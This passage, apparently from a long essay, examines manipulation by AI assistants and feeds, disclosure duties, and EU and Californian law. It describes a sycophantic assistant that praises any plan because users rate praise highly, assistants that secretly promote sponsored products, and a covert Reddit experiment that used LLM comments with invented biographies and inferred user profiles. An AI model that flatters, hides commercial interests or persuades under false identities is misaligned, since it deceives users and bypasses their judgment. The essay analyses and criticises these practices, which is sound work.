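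Companies owe this justification even to people who never use the product, because those people have to live with the results of elections in which its users vote. A company can't justify itself to them with a notice that only its users see.

### The hypothetical disclosure test

Dowding and Oprea propose a way to judge how manipulative an undisclosed influence is. They argue that influence is free of manipulation only if it meets two conditions. The first, "suitable reasons", is that the influencer believes the reasons she gives support her claim, even if she has other reasons to reject it. The second, "testimonial honesty", is that she intends to give relevant and truthful information and doesn't hide anything that bears on her intentions.

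Some influences give people no reasons. A cafeteria may put salads at eye level without telling anyone why. Dowding and Oprea consider such arrangements at least slightly manipulative unless the reasons are clear to the people affected. An explanation can fix this. Singapore, for example, writes to citizens and permanent residents over 21 about the rule that makes them organ donors unless they opt out.

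Dowding and Oprea use a hypothetical disclosure test to judge how manipulative an unexplained influence is. They imagine what the influencer would say if she honestly told people what she was doing and why, then ask how embarrassed she would be to say it and whether the people affected would feel manipulated on hearing it. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level would say that people tend to choose food placed there and that it wants them to eat healthily. A supermarket might have to say that it sold its eye-level shelves to the highest bidders. The cafeteria could put its statement on a sign by the till, but a party that had redrawn voting districts to keep itself in power would be very unlikely to say so publicly.

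To pass the disclosure test, an influence has to be one that the person would accept if she knew about it. It isn't enough that the influence would still work after disclosure. Dowding and Oprea discuss a Twitter user who knows that the algorithm promotes posts that provoke her emotionally, and who is still affected by them. She disagrees with the reasons behind the algorithm but can't override its effect, so knowing about it doesn't make it feel any less manipulative.

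In the feed version of Ana's case, an honest statement might read: "You paused over a clip of someone who had left her job, and people like you kept watching clips like it. We wanted you to keep watching, and we didn't check whether these people's experiences were typical." The company might be only mildly embarrassed to say this, like the supermarket. Ana would probably feel manipulated into spending her evenings on the feed. Her wish to resign is harder to assess, because the company had no aim concerning her job. But she would learn that the clips were poor evidence about what happens to people who quit, and she might reconsider.

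The arguing assistant passes easily if it told Ana everything relevant it knew. But if it left out how many new sole traders give up within a few years, the honest statement would include, "I didn't mention this because it might have persuaded you to stay." Breakey, in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation. The persuader sincerely believes her conclusion and supports it with reasons, but she deliberately withholds a true fact because she fears it would mislead the listener into rejecting the conclusion. The listener must also have no compelling reason to expect the omission. A jury has such a reason, because it knows that a defence lawyer will leave out whatever hurts her client. If the assistant had told Ana at the start that it would give only the case for leaving, omitting the figure would not have been rational manipulation in Breakey's sense.

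The flattering assistant does worst. Its statement would read, "I praised your plan because people give higher ratings to answers that praise them. I would have praised the opposite plan too." A company would be reluctant to display this next to each compliment, and if it did, the compliments would mean little to Ana.

The test is better at identifying what a company needs to disclose than at measuring guilt. Some people are hard to embarrass, and Dowding and Oprea themselves mention the complaint that some governments seem comfortable defending extremely manipulative policies. The reactions of those affected can also mislead. Ana's sister, who has wanted her to leave for years, might hear the flattering assistant's statement and see no harm in it. But if a company would prefer to leave a fact out of the honest statement, its users should probably be told it.

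The company also has to disclose its methods itself. Dowding and Oprea hold that disclosure by the influencer reduces the manipulation, but that an attempt at manipulation doesn't become innocent just because the target sees through it. A company therefore can't claim credit for transparency when a journalist exposes its methods.

### What to disclose, and who owes it

Several companies may shape one conversation. One trains the model, another builds it into a product and writes the hidden instructions, and a sponsor may pay for certain products to appear. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk observe that it is often hard to say who manipulated someone online, or even whether the question makes sense, whereas in Shakespeare's *Othello* the culprit is plainly Iago. It seems best to assign each disclosure to whoever knows the relevant fact and can act on it.

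| What to disclose | Who owes it | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the speaker is an AI | Whoever puts the AI into the conversation | Everyone who might take it for a person | At the start, and whenever someone asks |
| Whose interests it serves | The company that runs the service | The user | Before any advice those interests could affect |
| What it is optimised for | The developer of an assistant, or the platform that ranks a feed | Users in plain words, researchers and regulators in detail | When people start using it, and after each important change |
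| What it knows about the user | The company that holds the data | That user alone | On request, and before using sensitive details to persuade her |
| Why this item or answer appeared | The company that runs the service | The user who received it | On request, beside the item |
| What effects its maker has measured | The company that measured them | The public, including researchers and regulators | Once the results are reliable, and before wider release if they suggest harm |

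It matters whether a speaker is an AI because people often accept claims based on who is speaking, even though a good argument is good whoever makes it. If someone writes that he went self-employed and regretted it, his experience is evidence, but the story is no evidence at all if a model made him up. The number of people who seem to agree can also mislead, because ten commenters may all be the same program. The duty doesn't cover every use of AI in writing. When Ana has an assistant tidy up an email and sends it under her own name, she vouches for what it says, and her reader loses nothing that matters.

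*The Fake Friend Dilemma*, a 2026 paper, is about conflicts of interest in assistants that seem to be on the user's side while pursuing goals at odds with hers. Suppose Ana's assistant earns a commission whenever someone buys accounting software for the self-employed. Every fact it gives her about working for herself may be true, but she would want to know about the commission before relying on its choice of facts. Dowding and Oprea's work helps explain the problem. They allow an adviser to argue from the client's outlook instead of his own. A financial adviser who thinks fossil fuels are the most lucrative investment may leave them out of his advice to a client with environmental concerns, because he acts as her representative. A fake friend seems to represent the user in this way but is working for someone else.

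An assistant doesn't have to disclose every interest behind it in every conversation. Dowding and Oprea think that a teetotaller can recommend a local brewery's beer without mentioning that he doesn't drink, unless that fact is particularly relevant. By the same standard, the assistant doesn't have to mention the commission when it gives a soup recipe, but it does once Ana mentions self-employment. A disclosure in the terms of service she accepted months earlier would come too early to be useful.

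A plain sentence about a system's aims may help users more than a list of weights. Ana would know what to watch for if she read, "We trained this assistant partly on users' ratings, so it may agree with you too readily." A developer may not know that its training has had this effect, as OpenAI didn't when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The developer can still disclose what it rewarded and which tests it ran or skipped.

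Explaining why a particular item appeared means choosing the right level of detail. In Vaassen's example, a rejected applicant is told that her application activated one numbered node in the network and inhibited another. This might be accurate, but she couldn't use it. At the other extreme, saying that she was rejected because she applied is true but uninformative. He thinks people need to know the patterns that hold across many circumstances, such as that GOV-1, the system in the example, almost never accepts anyone without a degree. A pattern that raises the chances of a few unusual applicants by 0.02% isn't worth their attention.

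Companies can find such patterns without understanding all of a system's inner workings. They can change the inputs, record how the outputs change, and use statistics to estimate which inputs caused the changes. For Ana's assistant, a company could run thousands of conversations about career decisions and vary only which option the user seemed to favour. Vaassen warns that this approach may mistake a correlation for a cause and needs checking wherever a company uses it. A single explanation may also be of little help if it names only the smallest change that would have altered the result, because what counts as small depends on a person's life. One applicant could easily move house, while another would find it easier to get a better-paid job. Farah, who misread her feed, needed to know that her neighbourhood was a cause, which she couldn't easily have guessed.

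Publishing measured effects serves the public more than it serves any one user. A platform may find that a new ranking formula makes people angrier or changes which accounts they follow, but people outside the company can seldom discover this for themselves. If companies had to publish only the effects they had measured, however, they would have a reason not to measure. The duty therefore makes sense only if companies are also obliged to look for serious effects.

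### When a warning should come before the argument

Stevens and Casey's discussion of ordinary argument helps to settle when disclosure is urgent. They say we usually don't need people's consent before arguing with them. To argue is to present something openly as a reason, which invites the listener to check whether it is a good one. Argument therefore gives her "due notice" that someone is trying to change her mind, whereas a story can change it without notice. And if every attempt to influence a belief needed consent, asking for consent would need it too, since the question reveals that the speaker has an argument, and we would all have to stay silent.

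The notice can fail, however. Stevens and Casey say it works better when the listener disagrees with the argument. When an argument supports what she already thinks, she tends to welcome it without asking whether it should strengthen her belief. The notice also works badly when she is frightened, distracted or distressed. This suggests that Ana was owed more warning from the flattering assistant than from the arguing one, because the flattering one agreed with her and she mostly used it on bad days.

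Even clear notice may not be enough for what Stevens and Casey call momentous arguments, which bear deeply on a person's identity, worldview or central projects. An argument about whether to leave a secure career may well be momentous, while one for taking a coat is not. They think a speaker who suspects she is about to make a momentous argument should normally ask the listener first, though strong moral reasons can sometimes outweigh this. A listener might reasonably not want to hear even a good argument if changing her mind would mean giving up too much.

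An assistant could meet this standard fairly easily. If Ana asks whether she should resign, she has invited arguments on the subject, but not arguments that someone has secretly sponsored. If she asks only for help with a spreadsheet, the assistant shouldn't argue against her job. It could ask whether she wants to discuss the matter, and drop it if she says no. Stevens and Casey add that consent to one argument doesn't extend to everything the conversation might lead to, which matters because an assistant can continue a conversation for hours.

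### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a forum on Reddit, post their opinions and invite strangers to argue against them. In April 2025, its moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been testing AI persuasion on members without telling them. Over several months, the researchers' accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some accounts pretended to be people with relevant experience, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers had first used another model to predict the member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

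The researchers hid the AI's role, the invented biographies, the profiling and the experiment itself from the members they were trying to persuade and from everyone else who read the comments. They told the moderators, whose rules did not allow such comments, only after the experiment.

In their defence, the researchers pointed out that members of the forum had asked for arguments against their views, and that the team had checked every comment for harmful content before it appeared. They said that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to society to justify breaking the forum's rules, for which they apologised. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project but, according to the university, had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university later gave the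 lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

The point about invited arguments has some force. On Stevens and Casey's account, people who post in such a forum have consented to having their views challenged, perhaps even on momentous subjects. But they had not agreed to take part in an experiment or be profiled. A false claim to have survived rape is also invented testimony, which a reader can't assess as an argument. It fails Dowding and Oprea's honesty condition even if the rest of the comment was harmless.

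Telling members which comments came from an AI would have changed what the study measured, because people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Covert AI persuasion is also worth understanding because other people will use it. But volunteers can agree in advance not to know who they are talking to. The experiment that compared AI models with elite debaters worked in much this way, since its participants didn't know whether their partner was human. Such a study is less natural than one on a real forum, but that drawback can't excuse the false biographies, because the researchers could have tested the arguments without them.

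### When disclosure is not enough

A duty of transparency can't replace a duty not to manipulate people, because some influences stay manipulative even when everyone knows about them. Janice's father openly made her feel guilty about her trip, and the Twitter user's knowledge of the algorithm didn't free her from its influence. A platform could tell Ana exactly how it holds her attention and keep doing it.

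Companies may still treat it as a replacement, because a notice appears to make the user responsible for the outcome. Ana would have to read the notice, remember it at ten in the evening and resist a system that a large team had refined for years. Jongepier and Klenk, who edited a book on online manipulation, admit to similar trouble with their own precautions. One installed screen-time warnings but happily dismisses them to keep scrolling, and the other deleted email from their phone but keeps logging in through the browser.

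Experiments can measure how often notices change behaviour, but the objection is serious even if some notices do. People can study only so many explanations, and Dowding and Oprea note that too much information can lead to worse decisions. They judge whether information is relevant by asking what you would want to know if you had to make the choice yourself. Most users would want a few facts at the right moment. Researchers and regulators have the time and skill to find patterns across many users, so they need the detail, as well as the power to act on what they find.

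### Explanations that manipulate

Explaining a system to people is also a way of influencing them. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, considers Wang's argument about the FICO credit score, which more than 90% of American lenders use. The public can find out what kinds of data the score depends on, including whether people pay their bills on time. Wang argues that this openness leads people to treat the scoring rules as natural and necessary, so they work on their scores and stop asking whether the scoring is fair, which benefits lenders. He concludes that transparency can manipulate people by exploiting their vulnerabilities.

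Klenk doesn't think that follows. If the system is unfair, the fault lies with the system, and keeping its rules secret would hardly help. People also tend to accept norms as objective in all areas of life, so it is unclear why doing so here is a special vulnerability. He agrees that transparency can be manipulative, but thinks this depends on why an organisation chose one form of explanation over another. An organisation that makes videos because they help people understand the algorithm is not manipulating anyone, even if the videos fail, but one that makes them to win favour with users and academics is, even if those people learn something.

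Suppose Ana's platform tests two explanations for the furniture clip. Some users see "You paused over a similar video for nine seconds," and others see "Because you love craftsmanship." The second group watches for longer, so the platform adopts that explanation. On Klenk's account this is manipulation, because the company chose the explanation for its effect on viewing rather than to show Ana why she got the clip. The explanation might also flatter her into a mistaken idea of herself.

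Klenk's account is less convincing about notices that a company publishes only to satisfy a regulator. He lists compliance among the motives that can make transparency manipulative, but such a notice may not be meant to influence users. If nobody expects them to read it, it seems useless rather than manipulative. The account is also less helpful for judging whether an explanation works. Ana could still learn from a badly motivated explanation exactly how to change her feed, which is what Vaassen wants for her, and she could fail to understand a sincere one.

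Regulators would have to look at both motive and result. To check the result, they could test whether ordinary users who have read the explanation can predict what the system will do. For motive, Klenk suggests looking at which of the available methods a company chose, since some reveal reasons better than others. A regulator could ask to see the versions of an explanation that the company rejected and the figures behind its decision. Klenk tentatively suggests that a wish to inform should be a real cause of the choice, strong enough to produce the same choice in a range of other circumstances. It need not be the company's only motive, since that requirement would rule out almost every business.

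### Secrets and gaming the system

Companies object that full disclosure would give away trade secrets. Vaassen answers that users need to know which inputs change the outcome, which they can learn without seeing the code. He concedes that a person who asks for an explanation would find it hard to show in each case that it reveals nothing protected. A confidential outside audit could uncover bias or support a complaint, but it would not give the affected people the information they need to act.

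Gaming is a more serious problem, because an explanation that is useful to people also helps them game the system. Vaassen suggests that if students learned that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, they would join to improve their applications. The clubs might then become worse at teaching debate, and membership would be less informative about a candidate. Explanations can also increase existing advantages. If attending an expensive private university improved an applicant's chances, publishing this would mainly help those who could afford the fees.

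Creators have the most to gain from knowing exactly how a feed ranks posts. If a platform announced that a share counts ten times as much as a like, creators would beg for shares, and Ana's feed might become worse for her. Ana needs to know that pausing on a post affects what she sees, but she doesn't need the exact weights. Knowing that pausing matters would be of little use to creators, who already want people to pause on their posts. A platform can therefore tell users how their own behaviour shapes their feeds and give the exact formula only to vetted researchers and regulators. Some information can't be given to users without also helping people who would misuse it. If a platform explains how it detects fake accounts, the people who run them will adapt, so the platform is justified in keeping its methods from the general public.

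Vaassen's last worry comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that experts who must explain themselves to outsiders may come to rely only on reasons that outsiders can follow. An algorithm restricted to explainable patterns could likewise lose some accuracy. That loss might be too great for a system that detects tumours. Avoiding it is a weaker justification for leaving unexplained why a feed keeps showing a user people who have quit their jobs, since accuracy for a feed has mostly meant predicting what will hold the user's attention.

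## Disclosure laws, manipulation bans and whether notices work

Lawmakers have made parts of the duty of transparency law, mostly by requiring notices. In the European Union, companies must tell people when they are talking to a machine, label advertisements and explain in general terms how a feed chooses its posts. A smaller group of rules bans certain kinds of influence even if the company discloses them. The table lists the main rules in force in December 2026.

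| Rule | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Harmful manipulation and exploitation of certain vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Notice that one is dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
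| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 25 to 27 | Deceptive design, advertising labels and explanations of feeds | February 2024 (August 2023 for the first very large platforms) |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | A feed without profiling on very large platforms | August 2023 for the first platforms |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | Notices, dependence and emotional manipulation | July 2026 |

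The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the two manipulation bans unchanged. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

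### Notices that the speaker is an AI

Article 50(1) requires companies to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* limits this duty to AI systems that hold a genuine two-way exchange and communicate directly with a person. Companies must give the notice at the start of the first interaction. Those that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National regulators do most of the enforcing, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company supplies both the assistant and the model behind it, as the best-known AI developers do.

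A company doesn't have to give notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that she was dealing with an AI. The European Commission wants regulators to read this exception narrowly. But even a perfect notice would have given Ana no new information, because she knew from the first day that her assistant was software. Article 50(1) also doesn't require a notice for her feed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission's guidelines apply the article to AI companions but not to recommender systems, which don't converse with anyone.

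The Commission's draft guidelines rejected notices that appear only in the terms and conditions and treated the word "assistant" as too vague, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*. McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* adds that the draft called for periodic reminders where users may become emotionally attached. *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, from Slovenia's regulator AKOS, gives a reason for repetition: vulnerable users are more likely to forget during long use that they are talking to a machine.

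The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 and said in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

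California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not a person and suggest taking a break. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

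### What people do with the label

Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether knowing that a message came from an AI makes it less persuasive. They showed 1,601 Americans a message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. A language model wrote every message. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, others were told it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

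The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than 90% of people who saw a label believed it. Yet the labels did not significantly change how far people's opinions moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for conversations in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*. A model argued with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell by about the same amount in both groups.

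A notice can have a large effect when people are free to end the conversation. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot sold as well as proficient human staff when it did not disclose that it was a machine, but disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers who were told ended the calls sooner and thought the same chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The experiment predates modern assistants, and people who now consult an AI every day may be less likely to hang up on one.

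Participants in the two belief experiments had agreed to take part, so they stayed to hear the argument. In the sales calls, the notice seems to have worked mainly by ending the conversation early. That protects people from unwanted calls, but it may not help Ana, who opened her assistant because she wanted to talk to it.

Many companies will also be able to avoid a label like the one Gallegos and colleagues tested. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it. The European Commission explains that this duty does not apply if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance, for which a spelling check is not enough, or if a responsible editor controls the content. The exemption is sensible because an editor who vouches for an article can be held responsible for it, but a campaign with a diligent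 editor could publish thousands of persuasive AI texts without labels.

### How to tell whether a notice worked

A notice works if it helps people discount influence that deserves discounting, so it has not necessarily failed when people remain persuaded. If the message in the Gallegos experiment contained a good argument, readers were right to accept it whoever wrote it. The best experiment would give the same notice to people who had received sound advice and to people who had received slanted advice. If the notice works, only the second group should change their minds back.

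Experiments on nudges raised this problem years earlier. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in a hypothetical form, with some answers already selected, about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. These defaults still influenced people who were told about them, whether beforehand or afterwards with a chance to revise their choices. In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns and colleagues (2018) tested a default for donations to climate protection. Explaining its likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly weaken the default's effect.

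Defenders of nudges welcomed these results because they suggest that a default can work without secrecy. But the figures would look the same under two different explanations. People may have understood the nudge and been content to follow it, in which case disclosure worked as intended. Or they may have understood it and made no effort to resist, like someone who dismisses a screen-time warning and keeps scrolling.

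More specific warnings have had mixed results. Telling Americans that ChatGPT favoured the other party made them harder to persuade, but Ibrahim and colleagues' warning about an over-agreeable AI did not reliably reduce its influence. People may find it easier to resist a political rival than to distrust an AI that seems to be on their side, and the second warning also didn't identify which of the AI's remarks to ignore. This is a guess, since the two experiments differed in many other ways. Ana's notice would have been more like the warning about the over-agreeable AI.

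### Advertisements inside answers

The duty to label advertising is much older than AI. European consumer law forbids sellers to hide the commercial purpose of what they publish, and American regulators treat disguised advertising as a deceptive practice. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act goes further by requiring online platforms to mark each advertisement as it appears, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and give the main reasons why the user is seeing it.

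This last rule fits assistants poorly because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' material and disseminates it to the public, whereas an assistant writes a private answer for one person. General consumer law still applies, but it specifies less exactly what the label must contain.

In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with some American users. It put the ads in labelled boxes below the answers and promised that advertisers would not influence the answers. If the company keeps that promise, users can treat the boxes like any other advertisement. But users can't tell from the label whether it has kept the promise. To check, an auditor would have to ask the same questions with and without a sponsor and compare the answers.

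Labels matter more when the advertisement is part of the answer. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies and tested it with 179 people. Participants had trouble noticing the advertisements and rated replies with unlabelled ones higher. Once they learned about the advertisements, they found them manipulative and intrusive, and trusted the chatbot less. This counts strongly against the practice under Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test, because people objected as soon as they knew about it.

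In Shen and colleagues' experiment, some assistants secretly promoted sponsored products. None disclosed this, so the experiment can't show how much a "sponsored" label would have helped. Research on news websites gives a reason to doubt that small labels work. *Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016) found that fewer than one in ten readers recognised a labelled sponsored article as advertising. Those who did thought less of the article. A label can therefore inform people who notice it, but its position and wording affect how many do, and a company that profits when readers overlook the label is poorly placed to choose its size.

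### Explanations and switches for feeds

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria their recommender systems use to choose content and why some count for more than others. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily in the place where the feed appears. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version not based on profiling.

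Article 27 makes the terms of service the main place for explaining a feed, but few people will find the explanation there. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped its privacy policy entirely. The students spent less than a minute on average on the terms of service, which would have taken at least a quarter of an hour to read. Almost all of them missed a clause in which they agreed to hand over their first-born child as payment. The Commission has recognised this problem for chatbots and does not accept a notice buried in their terms.

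Switches reach more people, though the figures are patchy. In Gauthier and colleagues' study of active American X users, 24% were already on the chronological feed. Because the participants used X regularly and the option was one tap away, the share may be much lower where the switch is hidden in a settings menu. A right that depends on finding a switch tends to protect people who already pay attention to how their feeds work.

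Some platforms have also made it hard to stay on a feed without profiling. Facebook and Instagram offered one, but the apps went back to the profiled feed when a user left that page or reopened the app. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to make the option easy to reach and to keep a user's choice until the user changed it.

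Other controls do less than their names suggest. The Mozilla Foundation's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) analysed YouTube recommendations from 22,722 volunteers. The "don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations compared with a control group, but "not interested" prevented only 11%. If Ana had pressed "not interested" on every clip about quitting, she could still have seen most of the similar clips that followed. Volunteers who install software to study YouTube are not typical users, but the buttons presumably work no better for other people.

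In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a mock-up of a TikTok-like app with more precise controls. Users had sliders for how much the feed should rely on each of five kinds of data, including demographic details, past searches and behaviour such as viewing time. An icon on each post showed which kind had mattered most, and a diary linked the user's actions to later changes in the feed. Such a diary could have shown Ana that she paused over the furniture clip just before the wave of resignations in her feed.

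The 19 people whom Wu and colleagues interviewed valued this kind of influence over their feeds. But they were trying a prototype in a single session with a researcher who wanted to hear about it, and liking the sliders in that setting is weak evidence that people would adjust them in everyday use.

Even if everybody used the switch, some effects would remain, because people could keep following accounts that the algorithm had introduced, as Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest. A feed without profiling also need not be chronological. TikTok's, for example, shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so Ana would keep seeing clips about quitting if they were popular enough.

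### The European ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't rest on notice. Its first ban covers manipulation and deception, and its second covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, split the first ban, Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions:

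1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

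All four conditions must hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission tells regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because it considers violations the most serious interference with other people's freedoms and because they carry the Act's highest fines.

The European Commission explains the ban as a protection for individual autonomy, but the ban's conditions protect only part of it. A system that changed what Ana valued without leading her to a harmful decision would not break the rule, whatever technique it used. If she never sends the resignation letter in her drafts folder, a regulator would have to argue that the assistant was reasonably likely to cause harm to her or other users.

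### Where a case against the flattering assistant would be hard to prove

Suppose Ana resigns, her business fails, and she complains to a regulator about the assistant that praised her. The first condition is easy to meet because the company put the assistant on the market. The condition on technique is the first hard one.

The European Commission describes subliminal techniques as ones that can influence people without their being aware of the influence, how it works, or how it affects their decisions, values and opinions. Read broadly, this description resembles Colburn's test, because Ana didn't know that the assistant would have praised any plan. But most of the Commission's examples are stimuli that people don't consciously notice, such as very brief images or very faint sounds. Ana read every compliment, and a regulator told to interpret the ban narrowly would hesitate to call them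 subliminal.

"Purposefully manipulative" fits better, although nobody at the company wanted Ana to resign. The European Commission applies the term to techniques that companies design to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, and to techniques that "objectively aim" to do so, even if the company doesn't intend harm. A lawyer for Ana could argue that training the assistant on approval gave it an objective aim of pleasing her at the expense of her judgment. The company would answer that it was trying to make a helpful product and that the flattery was an accident.

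Internal documents could settle whether a company meant its system to flatter users. If engineers had warned that a training signal caused flattery and managers kept it because people used the product more, the flattery would begin to look deliberate. A company that withdrew the flattering version within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025, would have a much better defence.

The remaining possibility is deception. An assistant that claimed to have checked Ana's business plan against market data when it hadn't would have told her something false. But telling her that daydreaming showed courage is closer to an opinion, and it would be hard to prove that the assistant deceived her by saying it.

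The third condition requires comparing what Ana did with what she would otherwise have done. She was already tired of the payroll office and might have resigned without encouragement. Transcripts can show that the assistant praised her and that she grew more confident, but not how the same three months would have gone with a more candid assistant.

Experiments could provide the comparison for a group, which matters because the ban also covers groups. Suppose a company had randomly given 1,000 users who were thinking of leaving their jobs the flattering version and another 1,000 a neutral one. If 120 people in the first group resigned and 90 in the second, the flattery probably caused about 30 resignations, but nobody could tell which ones. For each person in the first group who resigned, the chance that flattery made the difference would be about one in four, assuming it stopped nobody from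 resigning. A regulator might accept this as evidence that the system distorts a group's behaviour, but it would be a weak basis for a claim by Ana alone.

Much of the harm may also be invisible in any single reply. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that when people treat an AI as a companion, harm usually develops over the course of the relationship. Each answer may be warm and appropriate, but after hundreds of small affirmations a user can come to see disagreement as a lack of care. An investigator who sampled twenty of Ana's conversations might find only replies that a kind friend could have given.

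The harm must also be significant. A lost salary and spent savings might qualify, and the preamble to the Act allows for harms that build up over time. But if Ana's business had succeeded, she would probably have no case, even though the assistant would have treated her the same way. The law here focuses on what Akbulut and colleagues call outcome harm, and leaves little room for the complaint that a company bypassed someone's judgment but happened to cause no loss. *Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* argues that companion AI needs its own theory of harm that accounts for how companies make money from intimate relationships. Without one, regulators will find it easier to measure lost money than lost independence of judgment.

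The Omnibus has at least made it easier to gather evidence about large developers. Under the European Parliament and Council's new rules, the AI Office can inspect offices, question staff, and order a company to explain its system and keep relevant data. It can also make companies' promises binding and fine companies that refuse to comply. The Office could use these powers to uncover the training signals and internal test results, but it could not recover conversations that Ana or the company had already deleted.

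The Omnibus also takes a different approach to proof in its new bans on sexual images. A company breaks the law if its system can foreseeably and reproducibly produce the forbidden material and the company has not put reasonable safeguards in place. The regulator can test the product instead of reconstructing what happened to a victim. Under a similar rule for manipulation, the regulator could test whether an assistant reliably praises opposite plans with equal warmth, and check whether its developer had tried to prevent this. But people often disagree about where encouragement ends and flattery begins, while they can usually agree on what a forbidden image depicts. Lawmakers would need to define the tested behaviour closely to avoid punishing ordinary kindness.

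### Protection for vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) forbids AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban does not depend on a particular technique, so a company could break it with methods that would be lawful if used on other people.

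Ana is an adult with a permanent job, and the list does not cover people who are having a bad day. Xu and colleagues think any such list will inevitably miss people, because vulnerability changes with circumstances. Someone may become vulnerable after a divorce or a diagnosis. The same person may judge evidence about medicines well but be easily led by anyone who offers affection. Rules for specific groups can also stigmatise their members and restrict them when they need no protection.

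They propose that an assistant should respond to signs of vulnerability in the conversation, such as growing dependence or repeated requests to confirm a suspicion. They would still take age into account, because a child may show no sign of the risk that matters most. This approach would suit Ana better than the legal list. But the company would have to look for signs of weakness in private conversations, and the same information would help a company that wanted to exploit its users. The list is cruder but easier for a court to apply, so it is probably the better trigger for a large fine, while assessing the situation is more useful for guiding how an assistant should behave.

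### Deceptive design and enforcement so far

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is easier to apply than the AI Act's manipulation ban because a regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm. It prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. However, it does not apply to practices already covered by European consumer or data protection law. Because it concerns interfaces, it could also apply more easily to a button that makes a feed hard to leave than to the choice of clips in the feed.

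In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, its first fine under the Act. One breach concerned Article 25. The blue tick had once marked verified accounts, but X sold it to anyone who paid, without properly checking who they were, so users could easily misjudge whom they were dealing with. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations were addictive by design. It relied on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. That duty could apply to Ana's feed as a whole, without proof that the feed caused any one person to resign.

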